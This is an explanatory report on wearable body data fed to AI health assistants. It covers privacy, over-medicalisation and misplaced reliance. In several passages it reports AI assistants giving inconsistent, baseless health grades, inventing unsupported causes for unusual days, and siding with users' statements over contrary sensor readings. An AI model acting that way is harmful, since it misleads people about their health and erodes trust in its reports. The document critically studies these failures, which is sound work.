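# Consumer body data fed to AI models: risks to privacy, of over-medicalisation and of misplaced reliance

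## How consumer body data reaches an AI model and comes back as advice

Consumer wearables are devices, such as watches, rings and patches, that measure the body continuously or often. For years they mostly showed their owners numbers and charts. More recently, their makers and the large AI companies have begun to feed these measurements to AI models, which explain them, answer questions about them, give advice and sometimes raise an alert. A connected health assistant is a chatbot or AI coach that can read a user's wearable data, medical records or both. Several reached the public in 2026.

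Feeding consumer body data to AI models has risks as well as benefits. It gives revealing data about the body to companies that mostly do not provide health care. It can lead to over-medicalisation, the treatment of normal variation or minor risk as a medical problem, with needless worry, tests or treatment. It can also lead to misplaced reliance, where people trust an output more than its accuracy justifies or reject one that is right. Each risk arises somewhere between the sensor collecting the data and the user receiving advice.

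### From a bad night to an answer

Suppose a woman in the United States wears a Garmin watch and carries an iPhone. After a bad night's sleep, she asks ChatGPT over breakfast whether she should still do the hard run she had planned for that evening.

Her watch measured her sleep only indirectly. It shone light into her wrist and recorded how much came back, which changes with each pulse of blood, while a motion sensor recorded her movements. Garmin's software used these signals to estimate when she fell asleep and how often she woke, and then to calculate a sleep score. A number that software calculates from sensor signals is called a derived metric.

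The watch passes its data to Garmin's app on the phone. If she has switched sharing on, the app copies some of the data into Apple Health, where iPhone apps store and read health information, and ChatGPT reads it from there. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, a help page for the feature, describes the same route for Oura rings and WHOOP bands. It also notes that some proprietary scores do not transfer and that ChatGPT may show a metric that differs from the one in the maker's app. The sleep score on her Garmin screen may therefore not reach the model.

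The data then go from the phone to OpenAI's servers, where they can be combined with her medical records. Those records arrive separately. She signs in to her hospital's patient portal and gives consent, and an intermediary company fetches them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) names b.well as that intermediary. She can also type in her conditions, medicines and family history.

ChatGPT answers her question using whatever connected data seem relevant. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) shows a mock-up in which the model suggests a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner, based on the user's recent activity and a missed workout. If she takes the walk and goes to bed early, the watch records both, and ChatGPT can use the new data in its answer the next day. This is a closed loop, in which a person's measurements lead to advice, the advice changes what the person does, and the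 change shows up in the next measurements.

If a user mentions that she is trying to sleep better because of an early work schedule, ChatGPT can also store that as a memory and use it in later conversations, provided she has left the memory function on.

Some people skip the official connections and give a chatbot their data themselves. David Shaywitz's *The Narrative Machine* (Timmerman Report, 2026) retells several such cases from the *Wall Street Journal*. One runner's tracker reported a heart-rate variability (a measure of how much the interval between heartbeats changes) of 60, which brought him "more stress than clarity". He now gives Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, his workout and sleep data as well, and asks what it all means for his training. An engineer in India combined his heart-rate data with his calendar and asked Claude which colleague was causing him stress, and Claude picked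 one. In both cases the model supplies an explanation that ties the numbers together, but that explanation can be wrong even if it is fluent.

### The person in the middle

A chatbot's advice usually affects the user's body only when the user acts on it. OpenAI states that ChatGPT cannot write information to Apple Health or change a hospital's records. If the woman in the example says that she has stopped taking a medicine, only her profile inside ChatGPT changes. The chatbot can, however, do some things in other apps, such as sending a training plan to her running partner.

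Automated insulin delivery, a treatment for diabetes, acts on body data instead of only giving advice. The patient wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. Every few minutes the sensor sends a reading to an algorithm, which predicts glucose levels and raises, lowers or suspends the flow of insulin. Most of these systems still need the wearer to report meals, but for much of the day and night the software doses insulin without a human decision. Diabetes specialists usually mean this arrangement by "closed loop". Because a wrong dose of insulin can kill, regulators in the United States and the European Union treat the systems as medical devices.

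A misread glucose level can lead to a wrong dose within minutes, whereas a misread night's sleep produces text that the user may follow, question or ignore. The user's chance to judge the advice is a safeguard, but a weaker one than it looks, because people often ask the chatbot when they cannot interpret the data themselves, which makes it hard for them to spot a poor interpretation.

The advice may also not change what the user does. Shaywitz tried WHOOP at least twice and gave up each time because, despite all the data and the advice its AI readily offered, he learned little that changed his behaviour. The company still collects measurements from users like him.

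### The products and what they read

Wearable makers offered AI coaching before the current wave of assistants. WHOOP introduced a coach built on OpenAI's models in 2023, and Oura made its Advisor generally available to members in 2025. Both mainly use data from the company's own device, while the newer assistants combine data from several devices with medical records.

Five of these health AI products appeared between January and March 2026. *The health AI agent rush*, by Théodore Christakis, a law scholar at the University of Grenoble Alpes, compares all five and finds nearly the same design in each. Each connects to medical records through an intermediary and to wearables and wellness apps, stores health conversations apart from ordinary ones, and comes with a promise not to train on health data. Christakis describes all five as available only in the United States at that time, but OpenAI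 opened the January waitlist for ChatGPT Health to users everywhere except the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Its medical-record connections and some apps worked only in the United States. The table compares the five products with those that Google and Apple released later in the year.

| Product | Dates | What it reads | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, later Health in ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Waitlist 7 January 2026; US launch 23 July; Android late November | Apple Health, or Health Connect on Android; US medical records; One Medical; Function Health | United States, free and paid plans |
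| Claude for Healthcare (Anthropic) | 11 January 2026 | Medical records, wearables and wellness apps | United States at launch, paying users |
| Health AI (Amazon) | 22 January 2026 for One Medical members; wider in March | Medical records, wearables and wellness apps | United States at launch |
| Copilot Health (Microsoft) | 12 March 2026 | Medical records, wearables and wellness apps | United States at launch |
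| Perplexity Health (Perplexity) | 19 March 2026 | Medical records, wearables and wellness apps | United States at launch, paying users |
| Google Health Coach | Preview October 2025; general release 19 May 2026 | Wearables, Apple Health, Health Connect, food logs, smart scales, medical records | Worldwide by subscription; record syncing in the United States |
| Apple Health with Apple Intelligence | Beta, September 2026 | Data in Apple Health; video of the user's movements | Beta; some features need the newest watches |

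Anthropic's entry is the least typical of the group. According to *AI Giants Vie for Healthcare Dollars*, the company designed Claude for Healthcare for care providers, and the connection to a person's own medical data began as a test with some users.

OpenAI's product changed the most over the year. In January it was a separate space inside ChatGPT, and health information from that space never entered a user's other chats. Users with access still had more than 70% of their health-related conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, and OpenAI dropped the separation at the July launch. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now use connected health data in any conversation, including those that aren't about health. For example, it can allow for a dietary restriction when it suggests a restaurant, or for a recent injury when it plans a family weekend.

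More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January, according to OpenAI figures reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. That total includes people who have not connected any data. The number who could connect a wearable grew again in November. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) described the Android version as announced but undated on 17 November, and Schwartz (2026) reported its arrival a week later in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*. The Android version reads from Health Connect, Google's counterpart to the Apple Health store, and so takes in data from Garmin, Oura and WHOOP devices. It remains limited to the United States, and OpenAI has given no date for other countries, according to Faisal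 (2026) in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*.

Google's Health Coach, which runs on the company's Gemini models, became available worldwide in May to anyone who pays $9.99 a month or $99 a year, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). But Thurrott's *Google launches screenless Fitbit Air and rebrands Fitbit app to Google Health* describes the link to medical records as a US feature. In an example from Google, one day's input might include a workout from a smartwatch, a food log from the app MyFitnessPal, a reading from a smart scale, the records of a doctor's visit and a night's sleep from a Fitbit band. The app reconciles overlaps and fills gaps before the coach receives the result.

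Apple gives its AI a smaller role. *Apple Health, now with AI* (Hilliard, 2026) describes software that identifies trends in the user's data and then directs the user to an article or video made by people, rather than generating advice. The software also scores fitness and movement from video. Much of the processing happens on the device, and Apple's servers are used only when needed, so the server stage in the example above is not always necessary. Hilliard admires Apple's approach and wrote while the feature was in beta.

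### What the companies say the benefit is

The main argument for giving health data to an AI model is that the data is scattered. A patient may have blood results in one portal, a surgeon's notes in another and two years of sleep data on a phone. Ashley Alexander, who heads health products at OpenAI, told reporters that the average US doctor's appointment lasts less than 15 minutes and that patients often have to sort through the fragments alone. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes an early user with several overlapping problems who said ChatGPT gave him a clear timeline of his medical history, plain-English explanations and summaries to give to a physical therapist. OpenAI chose the testimonial, but this is probably the easiest benefit to believe, because the task is mostly sorting and rewording, which language models do well and the user can check against the original documents.

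A stronger claim is that advice becomes safer when the model knows a person's medicines and conditions. Christakis cites a research paper on personal health agents which argues that medical history is a clinical safety requirement, because generic guidance that ignores an allergy or an existing illness can do harm. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reports an example from Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications. When Simo was in hospital with a kidney stone and an infection, a junior doctor prescribed a standard antibiotic. Simo checked it against her medical history in ChatGPT, which flagged that the drug could reactivate a serious infection from years before. Simo said the doctor was relieved to be told, and explained that she had only a few minutes per patient and that the records made such things hard to see.

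This is one anecdote from an executive at a product launch, so it is not evidence of how often such a check helps or raises a false concern. The mechanism is still plausible, because the decisive fact was already in her medical history and nobody had time to find it. No wearable was involved, however. The check also depends on a correct record, and OpenAI cautions that a medicine may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it.

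Doctors seem to accept some patient use of AI. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, which Christakis cites, 68% of physicians were comfortable with patients using AI for questions about medication and 64% for general health queries. But nearly half opposed patients using it to interpret pathology (49%) or radiology (46%).

The remaining benefit is earlier detection. The wearable matters most here because it measures on days when the wearer has no reason to see a doctor. One example is Google's Health Guardian, which Rojas (2026), in *Google's Fitbit Edge tracker arrives with Gemini coaching software*, describes as proactive monitoring that detects changes in blood-pressure and insulin-resistance trends. A wristband takes no blood, so it has to estimate at least insulin resistance from other signals. The feature requires a subscription. It came to the Fitbit Edge, a $179.99 tracker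 that went on sale on 27 October 2026. *'Health Guardian' makes its way to Fitbit Air users* (Diaz, 2026) reports that it came to the cheaper Fitbit Air in the same week.

### From answering to volunteering

Health Guardian produces push output, which the system sends without being asked, as it would an alert. The answer to the question over breakfast was pull output, because the user requested it. The Apple Watch has sent push output since 2018, in the form of notifications of a possible irregular heart rhythm, but these came from algorithms that each looked for one specific thing. In 2026, general-purpose assistants with access to many kinds of data at once began to send push output too.

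OpenAI's product has moved in small steps from answering users' questions towards offering health information unprompted. At first the user had to type a question. From 28 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user could tap a chart or lab result to get a personalised explanation, which took less effort but still required the user to start the exchange. According to OpenAI's help page for Health, ChatGPT may now also provide updates unprompted when new medical records arrive or when the system detects a new trend in the user's Apple Health data. On 29 September OpenAI introduced "dots", assistants that keep working between conversations, and on 28 October it began to let them send unprompted text messages to some paying US users. Faisal reports that the November update connected dots to health data so that they can offer reminders and suggestions based on it.

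Google's AI coach volunteers insights and has a button for questions, such as how to adjust the day after poor sleep, according to Health Tech World's *Google Health app launched to replace FitBit*. TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach* includes the complaint that the coach "inanely comments on things you've already done", and says that plenty of users wanted it gone.

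Irritation is the milder problem with unprompted messages. Someone who asks a question usually has a reason, such as a symptom or a training plan, that helps to make sense of the data. A push system must select which changes in a continuous stream of data warrant a message without that context. It does this for everyone who has the feature switched on, most of whom may feel well.

A health alert of this kind works like a screening test, and doctors judge such tests by measures that are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test flags, so a test with low sensitivity misses many who are ill. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag, so a test with low specificity alarms many healthy people. A person who gets an alert needs a different measure to judge how likely it is to be true. This is the positive predictive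 value, the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends on both the test and how common the condition is among the people who take it. The same watch with the same software can therefore give alerts that are usually right among elderly heart patients but usually wrong among healthy thirty-year-olds.

Alexander told reporters that OpenAI's latest models recommend immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid unnecessary escalation 99% of the time. The first figure is a sensitivity and the second a specificity, both from OpenAI's own evaluations. Neither figure shows how many of the people ChatGPT sends to the emergency room turn out to need it, which is what a user given that advice would want to know.

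## Where errors enter between the sensor and the advice

Even a model that always gave the right advice for its readings would mislead people when those readings were wrong. Most of the wearable data a connected health assistant receives is estimated, and other software often averages, selects or recalculates it before the model uses it. Mistakes can enter at each step. The user sees only the final text, where a bad reading, a faulty calculation and an invented explanation all look much the same.

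### What the sensors measure

Watches, rings and bands find the pulse using light, usually green. Blood absorbs green light, so the returning light dips each time a heartbeat swells the small vessels. This method is called photoplethysmography. Software finds the dips and calculates heart rate from the time between them.

Movement makes the pulse harder to measure. A swinging arm shifts the sensor against the skin and moves blood in a rhythm that the software can mistake for the pulse. A loose strap or cold skin also weakens the signal. Dark skin can in principle weaken it too, since melanin, like blood, absorbs green light. Bent and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors*, compared devices across the full range of skin tones and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between tones. They did find differences between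 devices, and errors averaged 30% larger during activity than at rest. The skin-tone result is reassuring for heart rate, but it doesn't show whether skin tone affects the harder metrics that software derives from the same light signal.

Heart-rate variability, one of those metrics, depends on the exact time between beats, in thousandths of a second, whereas heart rate needs only a count of beats. A common formula takes the difference between each interval and the next, squares these differences, averages them and takes the square root. Suppose a heart beats once a second and neighbouring intervals differ by 30 milliseconds, which gives a variability of 30 milliseconds. If the sensor misses one beat in a minute, two intervals merge into one of about two seconds. The measured heart rate falls only from 60 to 59, but the measured variability jumps to nearly 190 milliseconds. Makers' software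 can filter out a gap this obvious, but smaller timing errors are harder to spot.

Sleep laboratories identify the stages of sleep from brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone. A wristband instead infers them from movement and pulse, which also change for other reasons, so a user can put more weight on the total time asleep than on the minutes of deep or dreaming sleep. Even the total can be too high, because the wristband can easily count someone who lies still and awake as asleep.

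Maximal oxygen uptake, or VO2 max, is the most oxygen the body can use during hard exercise, and doctors treat it as a standard measure of fitness. A laboratory measures it while the person exercises on a treadmill wearing a mask. A watch estimates it, largely from heart rate at a given walking or running pace. Apple says it has validated its estimate, but independent researchers have found that it can be too low, by 13% on average, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*. With an error of that size, someone whose true value is 40 would see about 35.

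Blood pressure estimates made without a cuff are less certain still. A cuff squeezes the artery with a known pressure and detects how the blood flow responds. An optical sensor applies no known pressure, so its software infers blood pressure from the shape or timing of the pulse wave, often after the user has calibrated it with a cuff. The relation between pulse wave and pressure changes as arteries tighten or relax, so the estimate can drift from the calibration. Anyone who sees a worrying trend in these estimates needs a cuff reading to confirm it.

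Manufacturers also change their sensors and software between versions. A sudden shift in a long-term chart may therefore come from a new watch or a software update rather than a change in the body, and a model given only the readings cannot distinguish the two.

### How the readings reach the model

The simplest way to give a model wearable data is to turn it into a short text, such as the week's average sleep and resting heart rate, and paste that into the prompt, the input the model reads along with the question. Health-LLM, a research system from 2024, works this way. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer chooses the statistics in advance, so they stay the same whatever the user asks. A weekly average doesn't show two terrible nights, but the model may still answer a question about them.

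Pasting in the full records avoids that loss but leaves the model with a lot of arithmetic. *LifeAgentBench* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 22,573 questions built from the diet, sleep, activity and emotion records of 100 people. With the relevant person's records in the prompt, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 58.9% correctly. Questions that required statistics over a longer period were much harder, and the models that the team analysed in detail averaged under 6% on them.

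A developer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples from one field. PH-LLM, a language model for sleep and fitness coaching, is the best-known case. It still receives a prepared summary of the user's data, so fine-tuning can improve how it reads the summary but cannot restore what the summary left out. Training on expert advice might also teach a model to sound like an expert even when it has little data. One would expect this risk from the method, but none of the studies here report measuring it in PH-LLM.

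Other systems have the model write a program. PHIA, a research agent for wearable data, writes code to query the records, then uses the result to decide what to do next. Google tried something similar in an experimental assistant in the Fitbit app, which it offered to US subscribers between October 2024 and February 2025. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. One component identified the metrics, dates and type of analysis needed to answer the question. The system then fetched the data and calculated statistics such as personal bests and unusual values, and a last component put the results into words. In an expanded version, the model could write code for harder calculations after seeing the column names and first few rows of the user's data.

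The arithmetic in such a system is usually exact, but it may be done on the wrong data. The model can misread "last week", choose the wrong column or overlook a gap that starts after the rows it saw. Tian and colleagues also had their 13 models write database queries, and the best score, again from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was 55.7%. Most of the failures came from fetching the records. Only 36% of GPT-4o's working queries returned everything the answer required, but when they did, the model answered correctly 96% of the time. The benchmark is a severe test because it counts partly complete evidence as a failure, and about 40% of its questions compare several people, which a personal assistant would rarely have to do.

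VitalAgent takes a fourth approach. Its language model chooses among 29 tools, some of which are specialised programs that measure heart rate or classify heart rhythm, and writes an answer from what they return, without ever handling the raw signal. Its developers compared it with three other systems on questions about heart rhythm, activity and stress, with all four using the same language model. Some questions, such as "What is my current heart rate?", concerned the current window of 30 seconds to five minutes, and others concerned a longer period. In a second round, the developers gave the rival systems the correct values for measurements such as heart rate, so those systems no longer had to derive these values from the signal.

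| System | Current window | Longer period | Current window, correct values supplied | Longer period, correct values supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-LLM (summary in the prompt, with examples) | 48.8% | 30.0% | 82.0% | 55.8% |
| LifeAgent, rebuilt (calculation tools) | 54.5% | 28.7% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| PHIA (writes code) | 20.2% | 14.8% | 39.5% | 22.7% |
| VitalAgent (signal tools) | 86.0% | 55.7% | – | – |

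The second round helps to separate errors in the numbers given to the model from the model's errors in interpreting them. Correct values removed nearly two-thirds of Health-LLM's mistakes about the current window, so most of those mistakes came from incorrect input. Correct values removed little more than a third of its mistakes about longer periods, where the model has to combine many readings.

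PHIA's low scores are weaker evidence about the system than they seem, because a rival team ran the test on pulse and ECG signals, while agents like PHIA mainly work with activity and sleep records. The VitalAgent paper also acknowledges that its comparison does not separate the benefit of choosing tools well from the benefit of having better tools.

Specialised tools also introduce errors. VitalAgent had no tool for stress, and 122 of its wrong answers were to stress questions over longer periods. In another 53 cases it gave the wrong peak heart rate for a period. Its rhythm classifier detected 99.8% of the ten-second windows that contained atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, but mislabelled about 13% of the other windows. A rule that required three positive windows in a row cut false alerts to about one every five hours. With this rule, the system sent no alert for 74% of the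 real episodes, probably in part because it also holds back repeat alerts.

### One user's ten years of data

In January 2026 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, gave an early version of ChatGPT Health access to 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements from his Apple Watches. He asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and ChatGPT gave him an F. Fowler sent the report to his doctor, who disagreed with it and considered Fowler's risk of a heart attack so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless".

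When Fowler questioned the grade, ChatGPT described it as a rough assessment based only on device data and suggested that he connect his medical records. He did, and the grade rose to a D. He then asked the same question repeatedly, and the grades ranged from F to B. Claude, which he also tested, gave grades between C and B minus.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's account of the test shows where several of the errors came from. ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it based much of its verdict on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, which tends to be too low. It also gave weight to heart-rate variability, which Topol thought too uncertain to base a judgement on. ChatGPT advised Fowler to see a doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. Fowler charted that measure over the decade and saw big swings each time he got a new watch. Apple told him that it keeps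 improving these measurements, so at least some of the change probably came from the devices.

The remaining errors arose inside the assistant. It lost track of Fowler's age and gender between conversations, and it sometimes left out recent blood tests even though it had access to them. Neither chatbot suggested the test his doctor later ordered for lipoprotein(a), a blood fat that raises the risk of heart disease.

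OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the wild swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently between conversations, and that it was working to make answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said chatbots' outputs naturally vary. Both companies said their products were not for clinical assessment.

The grades varied partly because medicine has no agreed letter grade for a heart, so the model had to make up a scale and choose the weights each time. That doesn't fully excuse the variation, because the chatbots could have declined to give a grade, as they declined to estimate the age at which Fowler might die. He had better results with narrower requests, such as plots of his data or how his activity changed after he had children.

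This was one man's test of a product then available only through a waiting list. OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to all US users six months later and has released newer models since, so Fowler's grades do not show how it performs now. Later research on wearable data does not show this either, because it has mostly tested small or older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku in the study by Tian and colleagues.

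### Explanations that go beyond the data

Fowler asked how he was doing. People also ask about causes, like the engineer who wanted Claude to tell him which colleague was causing him stress. Two studies from May 2026 examined what models do with such data when it is not enough to answer the question, or when it conflicts with what the user says.

The first study, *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is by a separate team from VitalAgent's. It uses 829 unusual days from the phone and wearable records of US college students. A day counted as unusual if a student's activity, sleep or mood fell at least one standard deviation below their own recent average. If the values follow a bell curve, about one day in six will meet this low threshold, and often the correct explanation will be that nothing in particular happened.

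Three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, then explained each day using three amounts of data and two prompts, which produced 14,922 explanations. One prompt asked only what might have caused the change. The other told the model to keep to the listed evidence, mention missing data, separate observation from inference and express uncertainty where the support was weak.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked every explanation against 16 yes-or-no questions, each about one way of claiming more than the data supports. The score is the share of these 16 faults found in the explanation. With the simple prompt, the average was between 0.14 and 0.17 in each of the three student datasets, or two to three faults per explanation. Unsupported causes were the most common fault. The models usually described the drop correctly and kept events in the right order, but attributed the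 drop to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without evidence. They also sounded too certain and inferred psychological states or health problems that nobody had recorded.

More data did not reliably help. In one dataset the score stayed at about 0.17 even when the model could also see the student's calendar, classes and deadlines. In the other two the score fell overall, though GPT-5-nano's rose slightly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that context can give the model more facts to keep to, but also more material for a plausible story. For example, a model that sees an exam on Thursday may attribute a bad night on Wednesday to stress, whether or not the student was worried. This finding matters for connected assistants because much of their appeal comes from combining many sources.

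The stricter instructions cut the scores by 37% to 42%, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-5-nano's scores fell by about 60%, while Qwen's fell by 6% to 18%. In a few conditions where Llama had made almost no unsupported claims, the instructions slightly increased them. Cautious wording didn't always solve the problem either, because "This may suggest stress" is still an unsupported claim if nothing in the data points to stress.

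These numbers come from small models and from students, and a language model did the marking. Two of the researchers independently checked 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any fault. That tests whether people can apply the questions consistently, but doesn't show how often the language model was right. The general pattern of accurate descriptions and unsupported explanations held across all three datasets and seems more reliable than the exact scores.

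### When the user and the sensor disagree

A user's message is also data, and it can conflict with the sensor readings. For example, a user might tell an assistant that she has been resting all morning when her watch recorded a run. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) tested four openly available models on such conflicts. Each question had four possible answers, with sensor readings that supported one and a statement from the user that supported another. The sensor was always right by design. Each model was given 252 conflicts, and the readings came in three forms. The table shows the average results for the four models.

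| Form of the readings | Conflicts per model | Chose the sensor's answer | Chose the user's answer | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw motion numbers | 144 | under 1% | 97% | 2% |
| Event log from a smart home | 48 | 17% | 82% | 2% |
| Health readings with names and personal baselines | 60 | 34% | 9% | 57% |

When the user's account conflicted with raw motion numbers, the four models almost never gave the answer that the sensor supported. The largest, with 35 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest, with 4 billion. Training chatbots to be agreeable does not seem to explain this, because a version of Llama without that training also followed the user about 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the format. Language models learn from text like "I'm sitting at my desk" and can make little use of a line such as "body acceleration, mean: 0.2801".

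They support this with a measurement inside the models. A model chooses among the four answers based on the direction of its final internal state, a list of several thousand numbers. Any text in the prompt shifts that state, but only the part of the shift along a handful of directions affects the choice. The researchers divided the length of that part by the length of the whole shift. The ratio was between 0.03 and 0.08 for raw motion readings and between 0.07 and 0.17 for the user's statements. A random shift would give about 0.03 in a model whose state has 4,096 numbers. When the researchers pushed the state directly towards the right answer, 80% of the wrong answers became correct, while pushes of the same kind in random directions changed none.

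Products such as Health in ChatGPT mostly receive labelled readings, so the last row of the table is the most relevant to them. In that row, the user's claim no longer dominated, and two of the four models chose the sensor's answer about half the time. The paper describes the problem as absent for this kind of data. But in more than half of the cases, on average, the models chose an answer that neither the sensor nor the user supported, so they were still far from reading the data correctly.

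The team also tried a repair that weakens the influence of the user's statement inside the model. On motion data, it raised accuracy from almost zero to between 22% and 27.5%. Random guessing among the four options would get 25%, so the repair stopped the models from following the user but did not enable them to interpret the sensor data. It also lowered accuracy when there was no conflict, from 29–41% to 23–29%. The repair requires access to the model's internals. Any developer can translate the sensor's numbers into descriptive sentences, which raised Llama's overall accuracy from 4% to 15.5%.

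The study used artificial readings and fixed phrases, and it did not test ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Sensor data should not always take priority over what a person reports. If a watch records a good night's sleep but its owner feels exhausted, the owner's account may well be the better evidence. The worrying result is that the models tested chose between sources based on the format of the data, when they should have used its reliability.

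### What the benchmarks leave out

Developers mostly judge models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method of scoring. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026) reviewed eight that involve people's own health records in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* They could sort 27,801 questions from six of these benchmarks by type, and 99.5% asked for data analysis, such as looking up a value, calculating an average or comparing two periods. Only 0.2% were about the quality of the data. A similarly small share asked for advice based on personal data, which is what the products advertise.

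The percentages give every question equal weight, so benchmarks that generate thousands of questions from templates dominate them, but the gaps are still hard to dismiss. The few questions about data quality usually stood alone. A model might have to say how often a sensor disconnected, but it did not then have to account for the missing data in a later calculation. No benchmark tested whether a model notices a change in how the data was collected, the ability that would have helped with Fowler's new watches.

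The benchmark questions are also clearer than the ones people ask. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar note that users often start with a vague question, narrow it down, and expect the assistant to ask what they mean. All eight benchmarks that other developers can reuse allow only one exchange, and one of them labelled questions that needed clarification as unanswerable. Some benchmark questions, however, make no sense, such as "How many days have I slept for 519 minutes or less today?"

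The records also tend to be cleaner than real ones. Only two of the eight benchmarks collected data from real users, and the others relied mainly on synthetic data or existing datasets. PHIA's developers added gaps to their synthetic records to imitate real devices, but Tian and colleagues dealt with missing and abnormal values before writing their questions, and acknowledge that they did not test how models handle unreliable records. A model can score well on such a benchmark by correctly calculating average sleep from a complete table, even if it would not notice that three nights of data were missing because the watch was on its charger.

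### What developers have tried

One remedy is to avoid relying on the language model for arithmetic. Tian and colleagues built LifeAgent, which breaks a question into parts, fetches the records for each and uses fixed tools for the calculations. With a small model, it raised average accuracy on the hardest groups of questions from under 10% to 40%, though it still got most of those questions wrong.

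Another approach is to check the evidence before the model writes its answer. VitalAgent checks that each tool ran, that it returned the expected fields and that the results agree with one another, and makes a new plan if not. When its developers, Zhu and colleagues, replaced 30% of the tool results with failures, the full system answered 78% of questions correctly, against 71% without the check. When no tools failed, the check made no real difference. It catches tool failures better than misjudgements, and in three-quarters of VitalAgent's errors in the main test, the tools had run successfully.

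A checking step can also question the user. *Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) tried this with migraine warnings. A simple program watched for changes in heart-rate variability and sleep. Before the system sent a warning, a language model asked the wearer about things the sensor could not detect, such as symptoms or recent exercise. The system then updated the probability of a migraine with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by how much more often an answer occurs before a migraine than at other times. Suppose the odds are 18 to 29, or about 38%, and the wearer reports a symptom that is three times as common before a migraine as at other times. The odds become 54 to 29, or about 65%. Depending on the result, the system warned the user, stayed silent or asked another question.

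Over 60 days the program raised 47 possible warnings, 29 of them false. After it asked the user an average of about three questions per warning, only two false warnings remained, while sensitivity fell slightly, from 92% to 89%. But the trial had a single participant, and its figures are hard to reconcile, since the abstract gives a 34% reduction in false positives while the rates beside it, 61.7% and 12.5%, imply a much larger one. The design is more interesting than the result because it uses the language model to ask questions and gives the user's answers an explicit weight, rather than letting the model decide how much they count, as in the authority-inversion tests. It would still go wrong if the user misremembered or misjudged a symptom.

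Assistants that remember earlier conversations need a further check, because they can store a wrong conclusion and use it again. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management*, trained a small model to decide which lessons from past cases an assistant should keep. It agreed with the reference decision in 73.5% of 600 test cases, up from 53% before training. The tests used clinical tasks, not consumer wearables.

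The most direct remedy is for the assistant to say what it doesn't know. When Google's expanded Fitbit assistant lacks the data for a question, it tells the user what is missing and suggests something it can answer. Users may not like this restraint. Some 13,300 people tried the earlier version, and in surveys and interviews they complained when it couldn't handle some of their data and when its answers seemed obvious. Winslow and colleagues report that they preferred responses that used their own data to reveal new trends. A developer who follows that feedback has a reason to make the assistant report something new, even in a week when the data shows nothing unusual.

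## What users consent to and what their data can reveal

Users must give permission before a connected health assistant can read any of this data. Under informed consent, medicine's standard for such decisions, a patient learns what a procedure is for and what it might reveal or risk, then freely agrees or refuses. This standard suits a single test, such as a cholesterol test, because the patient knows roughly what the laboratory will measure and receives one result, about cholesterol.

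When a user agrees to let a watch feed an AI model, most of the data does not exist yet. Google told users on the help page for the Fitbit version of its coach that the coach would draw on their "historical and future health and wellness data". A woman who agrees in January can't know that she will be pregnant in June, but her watch will record the changes in her body. Software may also later become able to infer more from the same readings. And a single permission can cover many uses, so readings she shared for a training plan can also shape a restaurant suggestion or trigger a message she never requested.

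### Setting up Health in ChatGPT

Suppose the woman with the Garmin watch connects her data to ChatGPT for the first time. She chooses which categories of Apple Health data to share, perhaps sleep and workouts but not menstrual cycles. If she also connects her hospital records, she can check the conditions and medicines that ChatGPT found there. These choices are fairly detailed, and she can remove a source later.

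ChatGPT may also suggest during a conversation that the user connect an account. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks about a recent visit to One Medical, a chain of clinics, but has not connected her account there. The request then has a concrete purpose, which helps her decide, but her wish for an answer may also lead her to agree quickly.

Once the data has synced, a separate setting determines whether ChatGPT asks before using it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels. "Always ask" requires approval each time. "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read the data freely but requires approval for any changes. "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make minor changes, while riskier ones may need confirmation. "Allow all actions", which OpenAI marks as an elevated risk, removes the extra prompts.

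An action counts as riskier if it could affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo, such as emailing a friend a training plan based on health data. Reading someone's medical history to answer a question about dinner does not count as riskier, so an action can be "low-risk" even when it uses sensitive data.

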